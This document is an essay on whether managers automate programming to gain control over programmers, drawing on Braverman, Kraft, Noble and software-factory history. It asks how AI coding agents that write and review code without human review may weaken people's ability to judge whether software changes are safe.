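# Managerial control as a motive for automating programming, and its effect on safety oversight

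## What does it mean to control programming work, and how could that affect safety?

Managerial control over programming is managers' power to decide how programmers work, which includes the methods they use, how long a task may take and who has to know what. Employers have tried for decades to automate parts of programming, and AI systems now write much of the code at many companies. Companies usually cite productivity as the reason. Labour process theory, which studies how employers turn the working time they buy into work done and the conflict over who decides how to do it, suggests that managers may also have a control motive. They may adopt a technology because it gives them more say over the work or makes them less dependent on particular workers, apart from any gain in output. This matters for safety because the people who wrote a program have often been best able to tell whether a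 change to it was dangerous.

### A product that no one wrote by hand

In August 2025, a team at OpenAI began building a software product under the rule that no person would write any of the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the first five months. Engineers gave instructions in ordinary language to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which produced about a million lines, including the program, its tests, its documentation and the tools for releasing it. The team grew from three engineers to seven and merged about 1,500 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. People could review a change before it was merged but did not have to, and the team left almost all reviewing to other agents.

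ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026), a software vendor's summary of a talk by Lopopolo, reports that about a year in, people had stopped reviewing code entirely. Each engineer's agents were producing 70 pull requests a week, and Lopopolo might not know which programming language some components used. People still read the plans for large pieces of work and the definitions of how components connect.

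Suppose someone on this team has to decide whether a change is safe, such as one that lets the product read a wider range of data. She can read the design documents, run the tests and ask for a review, but agents wrote the documents and tests, and an agent will do the review. Her colleagues know what they asked for and which plans they approved, but they may not know how the program carries them out. She may still reach the right answer, because the team's automatic checks cover every line of code, which tired human reviewers rarely manage, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product. However, Lopopolo writes that the team does not yet know how well the design of such a system stays coherent over years.

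Much depends on whether the tool is a coding assistant or a coding agent. An assistant suggests code while a person writes, and the person reads each suggestion, at least in passing, to accept or reject it. An agent plans, writes, runs and tests code with little step-by-step direction. On the investor Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* podcast, two members of the Codex team described moving from assistants to agents as a shift from pairing with AI to delegating to it. At the time, their agent worked alone for up to 30 minutes; Lopopolo later reported single runs of more than six hours. In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before the team accepts it. This catches errors and ordinarily ensures that at least two people have seen the code. When one agent writes the code and another reviews it, the team may accept code that no person has seen.

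### Braverman's argument

Labour process theorists begin with the employment contract. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American Marxist Harry Braverman followed Karl Marx in observing that an employer buys "the power to labor over an agreed period of time" rather than a fixed amount of work. An accountant can calculate in advance what a machine will contribute to each unit of output, but not what a month of someone's time will contribute, because that depends on the worker's state of mind and history, and on how the work is organised and supervised. Early manufacturers tried to avoid this difficulty by paying subcontractors and home workers for finished goods. Employers who hire people by the day or month cannot avoid it. Someone must decide how the work gets done, and Braverman argued that the pursuit of profit pushes employers to take that decision away from workers.

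He found the method in the writings of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management". Taylor's trade was machine-shop work. A machinist at a lathe chose the cutting tool, the speed, the depth of the cut and much else from experience. Taylor counted twelve such variables and, beginning in 1880, spent twenty-six years running between 30,000 and 50,000 tests of their combinations. He condensed the results into a special slide rule that gave the best settings for each step, and his machinists had to follow instructions derived from it.

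Braverman read three principles out of this practice, each of which needs the one before it:

1. Managers separate the work from the worker's skill. They gather what workers know, classify it and turn it into rules, so that the work no longer depends on anyone's craft.
2. They separate planning from execution ("conception" from execution, in Braverman's terms). A planning department designs the work, and the people on the shop floor carry it out.
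3. They use the knowledge that they now hold alone to direct each step. Taylor wanted every task planned at least a day ahead, with the method and the exact time allowed.

The result is deskilling, the redesign of work so that workers need less skill or knowledge to do it. Taylor told a congressional committee that workers should not study their own work and keep the benefit, because they had neither the time nor the money, and because a man who found a quicker method would keep it to himself. He also conceded that bricklayers had probably discovered all of his colleague Frank Gilbreth's improvements many times over the previous 4,000 years. Braverman took this as an admission that skill was of little use to an employer as long as only the workers had it.

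Braverman argued that mental labour, once separated from manual labour, is divided up in the same way, and within a few years Philip Kraft and Joan Greenbaum had applied his argument to programmers. Newport's *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* applies it to coding agents. He was responding to Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's agent Claude Code, who had described running five copies of it at once. Newport fears that looking after agents takes much less skill than writing good code, and that programming will therefore shrink to fewer and worse-paid jobs. One commenter on the post objected that nobody considers programmers deskilled for using C++ or Python instead of assembly language, and that agents are the next step in the same progression. Another replied that a programmer who delegates to an agent also hands over the thinking.

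The OpenAI team only partly fits Braverman's scheme. Codex could not use decisions that existed only in someone's memory or in a chat thread, so the engineers wrote them into the repository, the project's shared store of files. This looks very much like how Taylor collected craft knowledge, although *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, says that attempts to make developers' experience explicit "can only go so far". But the engineers kept the planning and handed execution to a machine, which put them where Braverman would have expected to find managers. How secure that position is depends on whether people keep planning well once they have stopped executing. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) asks how he can manage work that he is forgetting how to do.

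### Autonomy, rules and consent

Braverman said at the start of his book that he would leave out what workers think and how they organise, and critics faulted him for this. In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Qin and Cheon (2026) trace the objections that he made workers look passive, romanticised the old crafts, and described only one way of managing.

Andrew Friedman distinguished two ways of controlling workers, direct control and responsible autonomy. Under direct control, managers rely on close supervision, detailed instructions and measurement, an approach that "treats workers as though they were machines". Under responsible autonomy, they give workers discretion in return for commitment to the firm's goals. Friedman thought that resistance and the limits of coercion increasingly drove managers towards responsible autonomy. For example, a software company may pay a senior programmer partly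 in shares and let her choose her own methods, a real freedom that also serves the company.

Richard Edwards distinguished three kinds of control by the source of authority. In simple control, an owner or foreman personally gives orders, plays favourites and dismisses people. Technical control is built into the equipment, as when an assembly line sets the pace. Bureaucratic control works through written rules, job grades and career ladders, so that company policy replaces the supervisor's command. Software work has examples of all three. A founder who dictates the design exercises simple control. Lopopolo's team built technical control into its repository, where automatic checks reject code that breaks the prescribed structure, whether a person or a program submits it. In *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*, former Meta engineer Merz (2026) reports that he had to generate at least 90%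 of his code with AI to get a decent performance rating, which is an example of bureaucratic control.

Michael Burawoy asked why workers go along with managerial control. In the machine shop he studied, workers made a game of beating their piece-rate quotas, which they called "making out", and took satisfaction in it. By playing, they also accepted the terms on which they worked. Something similar may happen with programmers who use agents. One programmer compared Cherny's five parallel sessions to the video game StarCraft, and people who enjoy working that way don't need to be ordered to do it. Many programmers also find the tools useful, as Newport grants, so we can infer little from their enthusiasm about what their managers want.

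### Three aims that look alike

A manager may automate programming to get more output for the same cost, to predict a project's cost, duration and result, or to depend less on particular people, so that no resignation can stop the work. Taylor pursued all three aims together. He expected the full benefit of his system only once cheaper men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines. These men were easier to replace and worked to times that the planners had set. Braverman therefore gives both control and cheaper labour as reasons for the reorganisation.

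The aims are easier to separate in programming. Hiring one exceptional programmer may be the cheapest way to get a good product, but the firm may be helpless when that person leaves. A schedule with generous margins makes work more predictable but reduces output. A company that pays two people to learn every component depends less on each of them but spends more. Of the three aims, only reducing dependence is a control motive by definition. Predictability is also a control motive when managers want it to gain more say over the work, but not when, for example, a customer needs a firm delivery date.

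A rule's effect can also differ from its purpose. The OpenAI team chose its own rule, and Lopopolo says the purpose was speed. But ZenML reports that newcomers were fully at work in about two weeks because the repository already contained what their colleagues knew. Such a team depends less on any one member, whether or not anyone intended this.

A control motive may belong to an individual manager who resents having to bargain with a few indispensable engineers, in which case letters, minutes or interviews might reveal it. Or it may show only in which technologies firms choose. Suppose several tools would do the job and companies keep choosing those that make staff replaceable, each for reasons that look purely commercial. Their choices would then favour control even if no one had ever mentioned it. Most labour process theorists mean something like this. Qin and Cheon report that Friedman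 and Edwards traced control to the pursuit of profit rather than to a taste for domination, and that another theorist, Paul Thompson, thought control was rarely the stated purpose of new technology.

This version can explain too much. If control serves profit, anyone can redescribe a purchase made for profit as one made for control, and no evidence would count against the theory. The control explanation is useful only where it predicts choices that cost and output do not. For example, a firm might accept slower or more expensive software in exchange for programmers it can replace, or turn down an equally productive tool that leaves the knowledge with its staff.

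### From motive to oversight

Safety oversight is the ability of people in or outside an organisation to assess whether a system is safe and to have a concern acted on. A control motive could weaken it through a chain of effects:

motive → form of deployment → location of system knowledge → ability to assess → ability to be heard

The motive for automating programming influences whether programmers get an assistant or an agent, whether they may refuse it, and whether a person must review the result. The form of deployment matters. In research by Holm and Lorenz, cited by Qin and Cheon, AI that gave workers orders reduced their autonomy at every skill level, while other uses of new technology created demand for new skills. Deployment also affects where system knowledge ends up, meaning the understanding of what a system does, why it was designed that way and how it will behave after a change.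 The computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this understanding is more in programmers' minds than in their documents. People who lack it, and cannot get it from documents or tools, will struggle to assess a change. Those who can assess it still need to be able to speak up to someone who could fix the problem, which organisational theorists call voice.

Each link can fail separately. A manager may buy agents to depend less on her engineers but still need them as much as before. Engineers may understand a system thoroughly but not have time to examine 70 changes a week. An engineer may also find a danger in a change but be ignored.

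Events at Amazon in March 2026 show that serious software failures can have causes unrelated to managers' wish for control. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents on the company's retail website in one week, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out. Amazon says that AI tools played a part in only one of the incidents it reviewed and that AI-written code caused none. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. It is harder to judge whether people inside Amazon could raise a wider concern. Roytburg cites a Financial Times report that a document for the review meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but that the reference was removed before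 the meeting. The deletion may have corrected an error or suppressed a warning.

Tighter control over programmers can also help safety oversight. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) describes a reported plan at Amazon to have senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies that it introduced such a rule. The rule would have taken some discretion away from junior programmers, but senior engineers would have known more about what was going into the system if they had time to read the changes.

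Oversight was also unreliable when people wrote all the code. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, Woodruff (2026) looks at seven large organisations that suffered outages within five days that November. They included Microsoft and the US aviation regulator, which grounded every departure in the country. He attributes all the failures to software and networks that people had designed, reviewed and tested in the old way. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage and traced it to a bug in a fix it had shipped in July. The bug had been on its servers worldwide for more than three months.

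## Were earlier programming methods introduced to control programmers?

By the 1960s, many American managers believed that they depended too heavily on their computer programmers. Ensmenger and Aspray trace several of the main changes in programming methods to companies' worries about finding, training and managing programmers in *Software as Labor Process*. A widely quoted 1967 study counted 100,000 programmers in the United States and estimated that 50,000 more were needed immediately. *Fortune* magazine reported that year that programming had probably become the country's best-paid technological occupation, and that some companies could not find experienced programmers at any price. Service bureaus in New York gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison and promised them permanent jobs on release.

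Training more people did not end the shortage, because employers wanted exceptional programmers and had no reliable way to recognise them. Ensmenger and Aspray cite an early IBM study for the belief that exceptional programmers were ten times as efficient as average ones. Ensmenger (2003), in *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over*, gives the study's ratio as 26 to 1 and notes that it had only twelve subjects, but the idea still became industry lore. Companies that did find good programmers struggled to keep them. Annual turnover approached 25%, and at one installation it passed 10% a month. These rates were not remarkable, since turnover at Ford's factories was 380% a year in 1914, but programmers who left could take their methods with them. John Backus, who invented the programming language FORTRAN at IBM, recalled that a program's success in the 1950s had depended mainly on its programmer's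 "private techniques and inventions".

Managers resented this, and some called programmers "prima donnas" or "industrial carpetbaggers". According to Ensmenger, department heads also feared for their own authority, and one insurance executive said that decisions had moved sideways from them to the manager of data processing. In the late 1960s, the consultancy McKinsey told executives that most computer departments were unprofitable because top managers had given up control to technicians. It concluded that "only managers can manage the computer in the best interests of the business".

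Managers also had more practical complaints about programming. Wages made up almost the whole cost of a software project, and large projects were often late and full of errors. IBM's operating system OS/360 arrived nine months late and cost more than half a billion dollars, four times its original budget. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) drew on that project to answer IBM's head, Tom Watson, who had asked why programming is so hard to manage. *A Management Approach to the Development of Computer-Based Systems*, by Turn, Davis and Reinstedt at the RAND Corporation, listed cost overruns, missed schedules and systems that did not do what their buyers wanted, and gave managers' own failings as a major reason. A manager who had been through such a project might want more control over programming simply to know when the next one would finish.

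### Languages that would need fewer experts

The first remedy sold was the high-level programming language, which lets a programmer write in something closer to algebra or English. A program called a compiler then translates this into machine instructions. Ensmenger writes that the developers of early systems such as FORTRAN and COBOL originally meant to eliminate the need for skilled programmers. General Electric claimed that managers could do their own programming with its G-WIZ compiler, and COBOL's promoters said that an informed manager could read a COBOL program and perhaps even write one.

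IBM went furthest in its "Meet Susie Meyers" advertisements for the language PL/1. It asked whether "a young girl with no previous programming experience" could handle both commercial and scientific applications without resorting to an assembler language, which is close to the machine's own code, and answered with an enthusiastic yes. It also promised employers a brighter future for their existing programmers, who could concentrate more on the job and less on the language.

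The advertisement is evidence that IBM thought its customers wanted to need fewer experts. But they might have wanted this because experts were expensive, hard to find or too powerful, and IBM had no reason to care which. The languages also freed programmers from the details of the machine so that they could think about the problem, as Glass points out in *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*. For that reason, FORTRAN would probably have sold well even to companies that were happy with their programmers.

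The languages removed much of the tedious coding but did not make programmers dispensable. Programmers still did the design and analysis, which had more prestige, so their status rose. The computer scientist Willis Ware estimated in 1965 that at least half of the hours in a project went into analysing and defining the problem, and argued that no improvement in languages would shorten the thinking.

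An earlier attempt to divide the work had failed in much the same way. In the late 1940s, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann described programming as a six-step process, based on practice with the early computer ENIAC. A scientist would do the first five steps, from the mathematics to the analysis of how the machine would run the calculation. A "coder", almost always a woman, would then write out the instructions. This was Braverman's separation of planning from execution, but it did not hold in practice. The coders often had to go back to the analysis to finish their step, and some scientists eventually left all six steps to them. One of the coders, Betty Jean Jennings, said that they learned to diagnose the machine's faults at least as well as the engineers could.

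### Kraft and Greenbaum

The sociologist Philip Kraft gave the control explanation its fullest form. An early version, *Pushing Professionalism* (Kraft, 1974), begins with the assembly line, where the moving belt sets the pace and a company therefore needs few foremen. Programming had no equivalent. Managers had few fixed rules for checking programmers' work, and most of them, including former programmers, could not tell a good program from a bad one, so they had to accept what the programmer offered.

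Kraft thought that managers found this intolerable even where it worked well. He cited the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg, who claimed that programmers were significantly more efficient when they controlled their own workplace, and argued that managers would accept some inefficiency to keep their authority. Such a prediction could help distinguish a control motive from a wish to save money, but Kraft did not name a company that had given up efficiency for this reason.

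At that time he judged that attempts to run programming like a factory had been "only partially successful". He expected managers to turn to professionalism instead. They would split programming into graded jobs and present promotion from one grade to the next as a career, so that ambitious programmers would police themselves. Employers would set the standards and the certificates, whereas physicians had kept both in their own hands. It is a more cynical account of what Friedman called responsible autonomy. (The certification schemes of the period failed.)

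By the time of *Programmers and Managers* (1977), Kraft believed that managers were succeeding with more direct methods. He singled out three:

- **Structured programming.** Early programmers could make a program jump from any line to any other. Structured programming confines them to a few patterns, mainly sequences, choices between alternatives, and loops. Kraft thought that this took away decisions about how to solve a problem, and he called it "the software manager's answer to the conveyor belt". Uniform code is also easier for a stranger to take over.
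- **Modular and ready-made code.** A designer divides the program into parts with fixed connections, and programmers fill in the parts or reuse existing ones. Kraft expected managers to use as much "canned" code as they could, which would leave less for programmers to invent. A programmer who works on one part may also never need to understand the whole.
- **Chief programmer teams.** Harlan Mills of IBM proposed teams in which one senior programmer makes the main decisions and the others assist, rather as a surgical team assists a surgeon. Kraft thought no form of organisation in industry more hierarchical or "status-bound".

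IBM openly promoted these ideas to managers. *Improved Programming Technologies* (1974) offers structured programming and chief programmer teams as a package, and a related IBM paper is titled "Management Concepts for Top Down Structured Programming". Kraft even saw the locked computer room as a means of control, because it separated mental work from manual work. Professional operators ran the machines, and programmers could not enter.

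He conceded that the inventors of these methods had not meant to deskill anyone. His claim was about the managers who adopted them. In 1974 he had argued that managers gave up efficiency to keep control. But in the passages of the book that its critics quote, managers mainly want to replace skilled and expensive workers with less skilled and cheaper ones, as a manager who cared only about cost would also do.

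The chief programmer team is an awkward example for him too. Mantei's *The Effect of Programming Team Structures on Programming Tasks* compares it with Weinberg's "egoless" team, in which all the members share in decisions. Mills's design gives authority to the chief programmer, who is still a programmer. A company organised this way may depend on one person more than before, although Mills provided for a backup who could take over. It is also unclear how many companies tried Mills's design. Mantei writes that both kinds of team had achieved moderate popularity, "if not utilization".

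Joan Greenbaum, a former programmer, reached a similar conclusion in *In the Name of Efficiency* (1979). According to Glass, she argued that managers used supposed productivity improvements to tighten their control, and she took up Kraft's view of structured programming but apparently not his other examples. She wrote that the programmers of the 1960s had come from "rebel stock", while their successors were technically knowledgeable but more plodding.

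Both authors relied on interviews with programmers and managers. Interviews can show how people experienced a change and how their managers justified it, but they are much weaker evidence of why a company adopted a method. They also cannot show by themselves that the work came to need less skill, which would take a comparison of similar jobs before and after. Because the occupation was growing very fast, the average programmer of 1979 would have been less of a pioneer than the average programmer of 1960 even if nobody's job had changed. Kraft was astonished that programmers so readily accepted their managers' view of the work, which he thought was nowhere near their real situation, but the programmers may have been right.

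### How the argument fared

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had given structured programming its name, so he had a stake in the debate. Dijkstra (1978), in *A book review*, complained that Kraft had stated his thesis almost without evidence. Kraft had written, for instance, that software managers routinely replaced older programmers with younger and cheaper ones. Dijkstra could not believe this of any manager he had met, because competent people were so scarce that replacing them would have been foolish. He admitted that he might never have met the average manager. Kraft had also quoted an article to show how close manufacturers were to doing without most programmers. Dijkstra checked the article and found that it did not support the claim.

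Dijkstra argued that machines had taken over the clerical parts of programming while the difficult parts remained. Since people were also attempting more ambitious applications, programming as a whole needed more intellectual sophistication than before. He thought older programmers with little formal training might well have trouble finding work, but for the opposite reason to the one Kraft gave. He added that if companies divided up the work, they might be trying to create jobs that less gifted people could do. Here Dijkstra conceded more than he seems to have noticed, because a division of labour that lets less skilled people contribute is close to what Kraft was describing. The two men differ mainly over why managers wanted it.

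Glass, writing about three decades after the two books, listed predictions that had failed. Structured programming had given way to object-oriented programming, which he said nobody accused of deskilling programmers. Kraft expected the work to become more fragmented, but Glass replied that software had become more complex and programmers still had to cope with it. Kraft also thought that managers could bring maintenance, the repair and alteration of existing programs, under bureaucratic control especially quickly. Glass replied that it was still not under control. He answered the point about the locked computer room by noting that computers were now everywhere.

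The first of these points is weaker than it looks. The patterns of structured programming became part of nearly every later language, so programmers absorbed the method more than they abandoned it. Ensmenger and Aspray also quote Brad Cox, a leading advocate of object-oriented programming, who hoped to turn programming from a craft like the cottage industries of colonial America into an enterprise like modern manufacturing. Cox still had the ambition that alarmed Kraft, though the method had changed. Even Glass, who thinks that high-level languages made programmers more creative, would "assert" that managers supported methodologies to impose more control on programming.

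Ensmenger and Aspray suggest testing Kraft's claim another way, by looking at the share of women among programmers. Employers have often hired women as cheaper replacements when they made skilled work routine, so this share should have risen if Kraft was right. In a 1964 survey, 76% of respondents expected it to rise. But women's share in computing has fallen since the early 1980s. This is some evidence against deskilling, although many things besides the skill required can keep women out of a job.

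The sociologist Enid Mumford, who had studied computer specialists directly, wrote in 1971 that the philosophy of "job reducers and job simplifiers", the followers of Taylor, had not been accepted in data processing. Her verdict, which is sometimes set against Kraft's, predates IBM's package of 1974 and so cannot show what those methods did. It does show that Taylor's followers had made little headway before then, in the years when managers were complaining most loudly. Mumford also found that most programmers valued responsibility, recognition and the chance to develop more than the money, so an employer who imposed strict controls in a tight labour market could expect resignations.

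Managers' strategies also changed as their problems did. Friedman and Cornford, in *Computer Systems Development*, divide the history of computing in organisations into three phases, according to what held it back: first hardware, then software production, and finally users' needs. The programmer shortage and Kraft's three methods belong to the second phase, when companies were trying to overcome the software bottleneck. Stricter control over coding would have done little for a company in the third phase, whose main difficulty was finding out what its users wanted.

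Ensmenger and Aspray raise a more general objection, which applies to much of the evidence on both sides. Historians know these methods largely from trade journals, textbooks and advertisements, which describe how managers wanted programming to work. Few sources record what typical programmers thought or did. For decades, management writers confidently claimed that some new method would end companies' dependence on individual programmers. Read uncritically, these claims seem to support Kraft, but the writers would hardly have needed to keep making them if an earlier method had succeeded. Ensmenger concludes that programmers in this period generally kept their status and autonomy and even extended them.

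### Two ways to automate a machinist

The best evidence of a control motive from these decades comes from metalworking. Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal to shape. Machinists traditionally worked them with cranks and levers and judged the cut by hand, ear and eye. *Social choice in machine design* (Noble, 1979) compares two ways of automating this work that engineers developed soon after the Second World War.

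The first was record-playback, which General Electric and a few smaller firms built in 1946 and 1947. A machinist made one part in the ordinary way while the machine recorded its own movements on magnetic tape. The machine could then play back the tape to make identical parts. The second was numerical control. Office staff used the blueprint to describe the part mathematically, worked out the cutting tool's path and broke it down into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. The machinist contributed nothing to the tape. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

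Numerical control prevailed, and record-playback was hardly ever marketed. Noble argues that this was partly because record-playback left machinists in charge. Both systems were accurate to a thousandth of an inch, and record-playback seemed well suited to small workshops because it needed no programmers or computers. But large firms had been fighting their machinists for years. In 1946 machinists led the biggest strike in General Electric's history, and soon afterwards the company's engineers began their automation project in secret. One person who saw a demonstration of record-playback asked instead for something that "will do what we say, not what we do". A senior engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds, cuts and output, whereas numerical control gave that control to management, "and why shouldn't we have it?"

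The debate over programming has no evidence as direct as this engineer's account. He was speaking long after the events, but he had helped make the choice he described, and he had no obvious reason to invent a motive that Noble's readers would dislike.

Noble also sets out the rival explanation. The Air Force wanted wing sections and engine parts so complex that the cutting tool had to move along four or five axes, which neither record-playback nor manual methods could manage. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the jigs and templates that guide a cut. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959, and from 1955 it bought, installed and maintained more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. Until then, only one machine-tool builder had been interested enough to invest its own money. An aircraft company that preferred record-playback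 would have had to turn down free equipment and, quite possibly, the contracts that required it.

Noble instead argues that because of the government subsidy, companies had little need to minimise costs, so their distrust of workers could shape the choice more freely. But performance may have decided the choice even if cost did not. According to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, even sympathetic historians had doubts about the book Noble later wrote on the subject. David Brody, who shared his interest in workers' control, accused him of dogmatism, and Merritt Roe Smith thought he neglected economic explanations.

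B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die company, raised another objection in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that small workshops had embraced numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts, and that he had never seen the change succeed unless an experienced machinist was in charge. He cited an estimate by the National Machine Tool Builders Association that such workshops had about 90% of the machines. The journalist James Fallows replied with an industry survey that found 60% of them in plants with more than 100 employees, although small firms were catching up. The 90% figure was probably wrong, but Kuttner's explanation may still hold for the firms he knew.

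Noble's case is stronger on how companies used the machines. He compares a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, with a state-owned factory in Kongsberg, Norway, that made similar products on the same types of computerised machine. In Lynn, operators were not allowed to edit the programs, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed at night, when no programmer was there, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. In Kongsberg, where a programmer told Noble that "the operator knows best", the company trained all the operators in programming, and they routinely edited the programs for safety, quality and convenience.

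Managers in Lynn apparently accepted faulty parts and idle machines to keep operators away from the programs, which we would not expect if cost were their only concern. They may have sincerely doubted, as the programmers did, that operators could do the work. When Noble asked two managers at a Connecticut plant about this, they first gave technical reasons. After he answered each of them, one manager confided that they did not want the operators to do it. Still, Noble gives no figures for the losses in Lynn. The Norwegian factory also had an unusually strong union, which had won a formal say over new technology, so its managers may not have been free to lock the controls even if they had wanted to.

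The machines did not give managers the control they expected. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained errors, so someone who understood metal had to stand by and intervene. Many manufacturers first put unskilled people on the machines but soon changed their minds, because a crash was very expensive. Operators used the override dials to run the machines at 70% or 80% of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming them at 130%, and others locked the dials, which stopped operators from making adjustments the parts needed. *Automation and skill* (Adler, 1987) found the same tendency more widely, reporting that the latest research in several countries suggested automation generally worked best when it enhanced people's skills instead of replacing them.

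### Motive and outcome

A defender of Kraft and Greenbaum can reply that a failed attempt at control is still an attempt. Noble insisted on this distinction for machine tools, where he thought managers had wanted control and largely failed to get it. Greenbaum, restating her view in 1999, likewise wrote of management "attempts" to control and coordinate work. The reply is sound in that Glass's list of failed predictions does not settle whether managers wanted control. But it also means that evidence of their motive has to come from what they said and chose at the time.

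There is evidence that a wish for control influenced the choice of machine tools, though military money and difficult parts might have led to the same choice anyway. The evidence for programming is thinner. Many managers plainly resented their dependence on programmers, and sellers promised to end it. The management literature is useful here because it is better evidence of what people wanted than of what they did, but many of those people were consultants, editors and salesmen, not the people who chose the methods. The people who chose them also had late projects and large wage bills to worry about. It is reasonable to conclude that a wish for control was common and helped to sell new methods. Kraft's stronger claim, that managers would accept lower efficiency in exchange for control, remains unproven for programming.

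Whatever the motive, companies still needed skilled programmers, who stayed well paid and hard to supervise. Individual programmers did lose some freedom, such as being able to make a program jump to any point in its code, but few would want it back. A regular structure makes a program easier for a stranger to take over, and so makes its author easier to replace, but it also makes the program easier for a colleague to check.

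## What happened when companies built software factories?

A software factory is an organisation that produces software with standard procedures, shared tools and divided labour. Since 2026, companies have also used the name for pipelines of AI agents. Kraft wrote about methods that a manager could introduce one project at a time, but the companies that built factories wanted to change how they ran all their projects. The managers at one of these companies later explained why they had tried this and why it ended.

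### Two proposals and the first factory

Michael Cusumano, a management researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the main historian of these factories. In *Shifting Economies* (1991), he traces the idea to two proposals from 1968. In one, R. W. Bemer, an engineer at General Electric, wanted programmers to write, test and run their programs entirely inside "a programming environment residing upon and controlled by a computer". It would supply standard tools, which Bemer hoped would narrow productivity differences between programmers. It would also keep financial records, so that managers could use the cost of one project to estimate the cost of the next. In *Straightening Out Programming Languages* (1969), Bemer put the world's investment in software at $36 billion, one and a half times the value of all installed computers. General Electric's interest ended in 1970, when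 it left the computer business.

M. D. McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed a different kind of factory, one that would make standard software parts. In *Mass Produced Software Components* (1969), his talk to a NATO conference, he complained that hardware makers were industrialists while "we are the crofters". His factory would produce many versions of each part rather than many copies of a finished program, since copying was trivial. A programmer who needed to calculate a sine would order a routine from a catalogue that offered ten levels of precision, two kinds of arithmetic, five ranges of input and three degrees of error checking. The factory would generate these 300 versions from a few adjustable models, and buyers could treat each part as a black box.

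McIlroy wanted to staff a pilot plant like a big software project, but "with the masses of coders removed". He wanted people of research calibre for the remaining work, and his complaint was about waste, though the phrase would have alarmed Braverman. Bell Laboratories had about 100 general-purpose computers from a dozen manufacturers, and its staff had to write much the same supporting software for each. McIlroy's factory would have let programmers build on code they had never read, whereas Bemer's would have given managers more information about programmers' work.

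Hitachi already had a separate factory for each major product when it opened its Software Works in 1969, and it was the first company to call a software facility a factory. Cusumano reports that its managers also faced a severe shortage of programmers and many complaints about defects, mostly in software that Hitachi had imported from the American company RCA. Every Hitachi factory had to follow the company's accounting rules, so software managers had to work out what each stage of development cost. These are ordinary commercial reasons, although a shortage of programmers gives programmers more bargaining power as well as raising their pay.

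### Projects that executives could not see into

The best-documented factory belonged to System Development Corporation (SDC), a Californian company that split off from RAND in the 1950s to write the software for SAGE, the first American computerised air defence system. Cusumano (1988) describes the factory in *System Development Corporation*, drawing on an official company history and interviews with managers, mainly Jack Munson, who ran the factory, and Ronald Atchley, who joined it in 1977.

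Until 1969, SDC was a non-profit with a steady supply of government work. It then had to compete for contracts, and its staff fell from a peak of 4,300 in 1963 to 2,000 by 1971. That year the board hired George Mueller, a former NASA manager, to rescue it. SDC mostly built large, novel systems at fixed prices or under cost ceilings, so it lost money whenever a project ran over budget, as most did. Teams usually worked near the customer, far from headquarters in Santa Monica, and chose their own tools and methods. Munson recalled spending most of his time on an aeroplane because two or three big projects were in trouble and "management wasn't getting visibility into them".

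Mueller set up a research team in 1972. Two of its members, Bratman and Court (1975), in *The Software Factory*, gave the purpose of SDC's wider programme as making software more reliable and controlling its cost. They named five problems:

1. SDC had no standard process. Teams partly reinvented it for each system and could not accurately predict the time and resources they would need.
2. Managers judged progress by the amount of code written, which told them little about whether the design was complete or the code followed it. They found out during system testing, when corrections were slow and very expensive.
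3. Customers changed their requirements, or disagreed with SDC about what the requirements meant.
4. Most tools helped with coding and debugging, which accounted for only about 20% of development costs.
5. Programmers wrote new code even where earlier systems had used similar logic.

None of these is a complaint about indispensable or overpaid programmers. A published article might well omit such a complaint, but Munson did not make it in his interviews either, and he was frank about much else. He said his first goal was to "get control of an uncontrolled process", by which he meant finishing a project on time and at roughly the price SDC had bid. He would look for ways to make software more cheaply after that. SDC therefore wanted predictability before productivity, and its fixed prices are enough to explain why.

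### How the factory worked

The factory opened in December 1976 with about 200 programmers. Munson considered its procedures most important, followed by its organisation and then its tools. The research team had begun with the tools, but he stopped that work for about a year because he thought tools were of little use until people agreed on a method.

The procedures were in the *Software Development Manual*. Munson's team compiled it over a year and a half, studying the records of earlier projects and interviewing the people who had worked on them to find out what had gone well. The manual divided every project into six phases, from planning to maintenance, and each phase had to end in a specified product that the company could review. Unlike Taylor's machinists, some of SDC's best engineers helped write the rules, which mostly covered the order of the work, the documents and the style of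 design. Munson compared the manual to a builder's handbook, because builders don't reinvent the process for each building.

The most important tool was IMPACT, a program that stored a project's tasks, deadlines and staffing and recorded which parts of the software depended on which. A manager could use it to "pull a thread" and see how far each connected part had progressed. Project managers first had to define every element of a project and its relationship to the others, so much of the new discipline fell on them rather than on the programmers. Some of the other planned tools never appeared, and the staff had to trace requirements to the code by hand.

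The factory's organisation came closest to Braverman's separation of planning from execution. Project managers stayed at the customer's site, where they designed the overall system and wrote its specification. At the factory, one group then turned the specification into a detailed design, another wrote the code and another tested it. SDC split the work for two reasons. Specialists were scarce and disliked moving around the country, so it made sense to bring the work to them. Executives could also inspect the project at every handover, because each group had to deliver a finished product.

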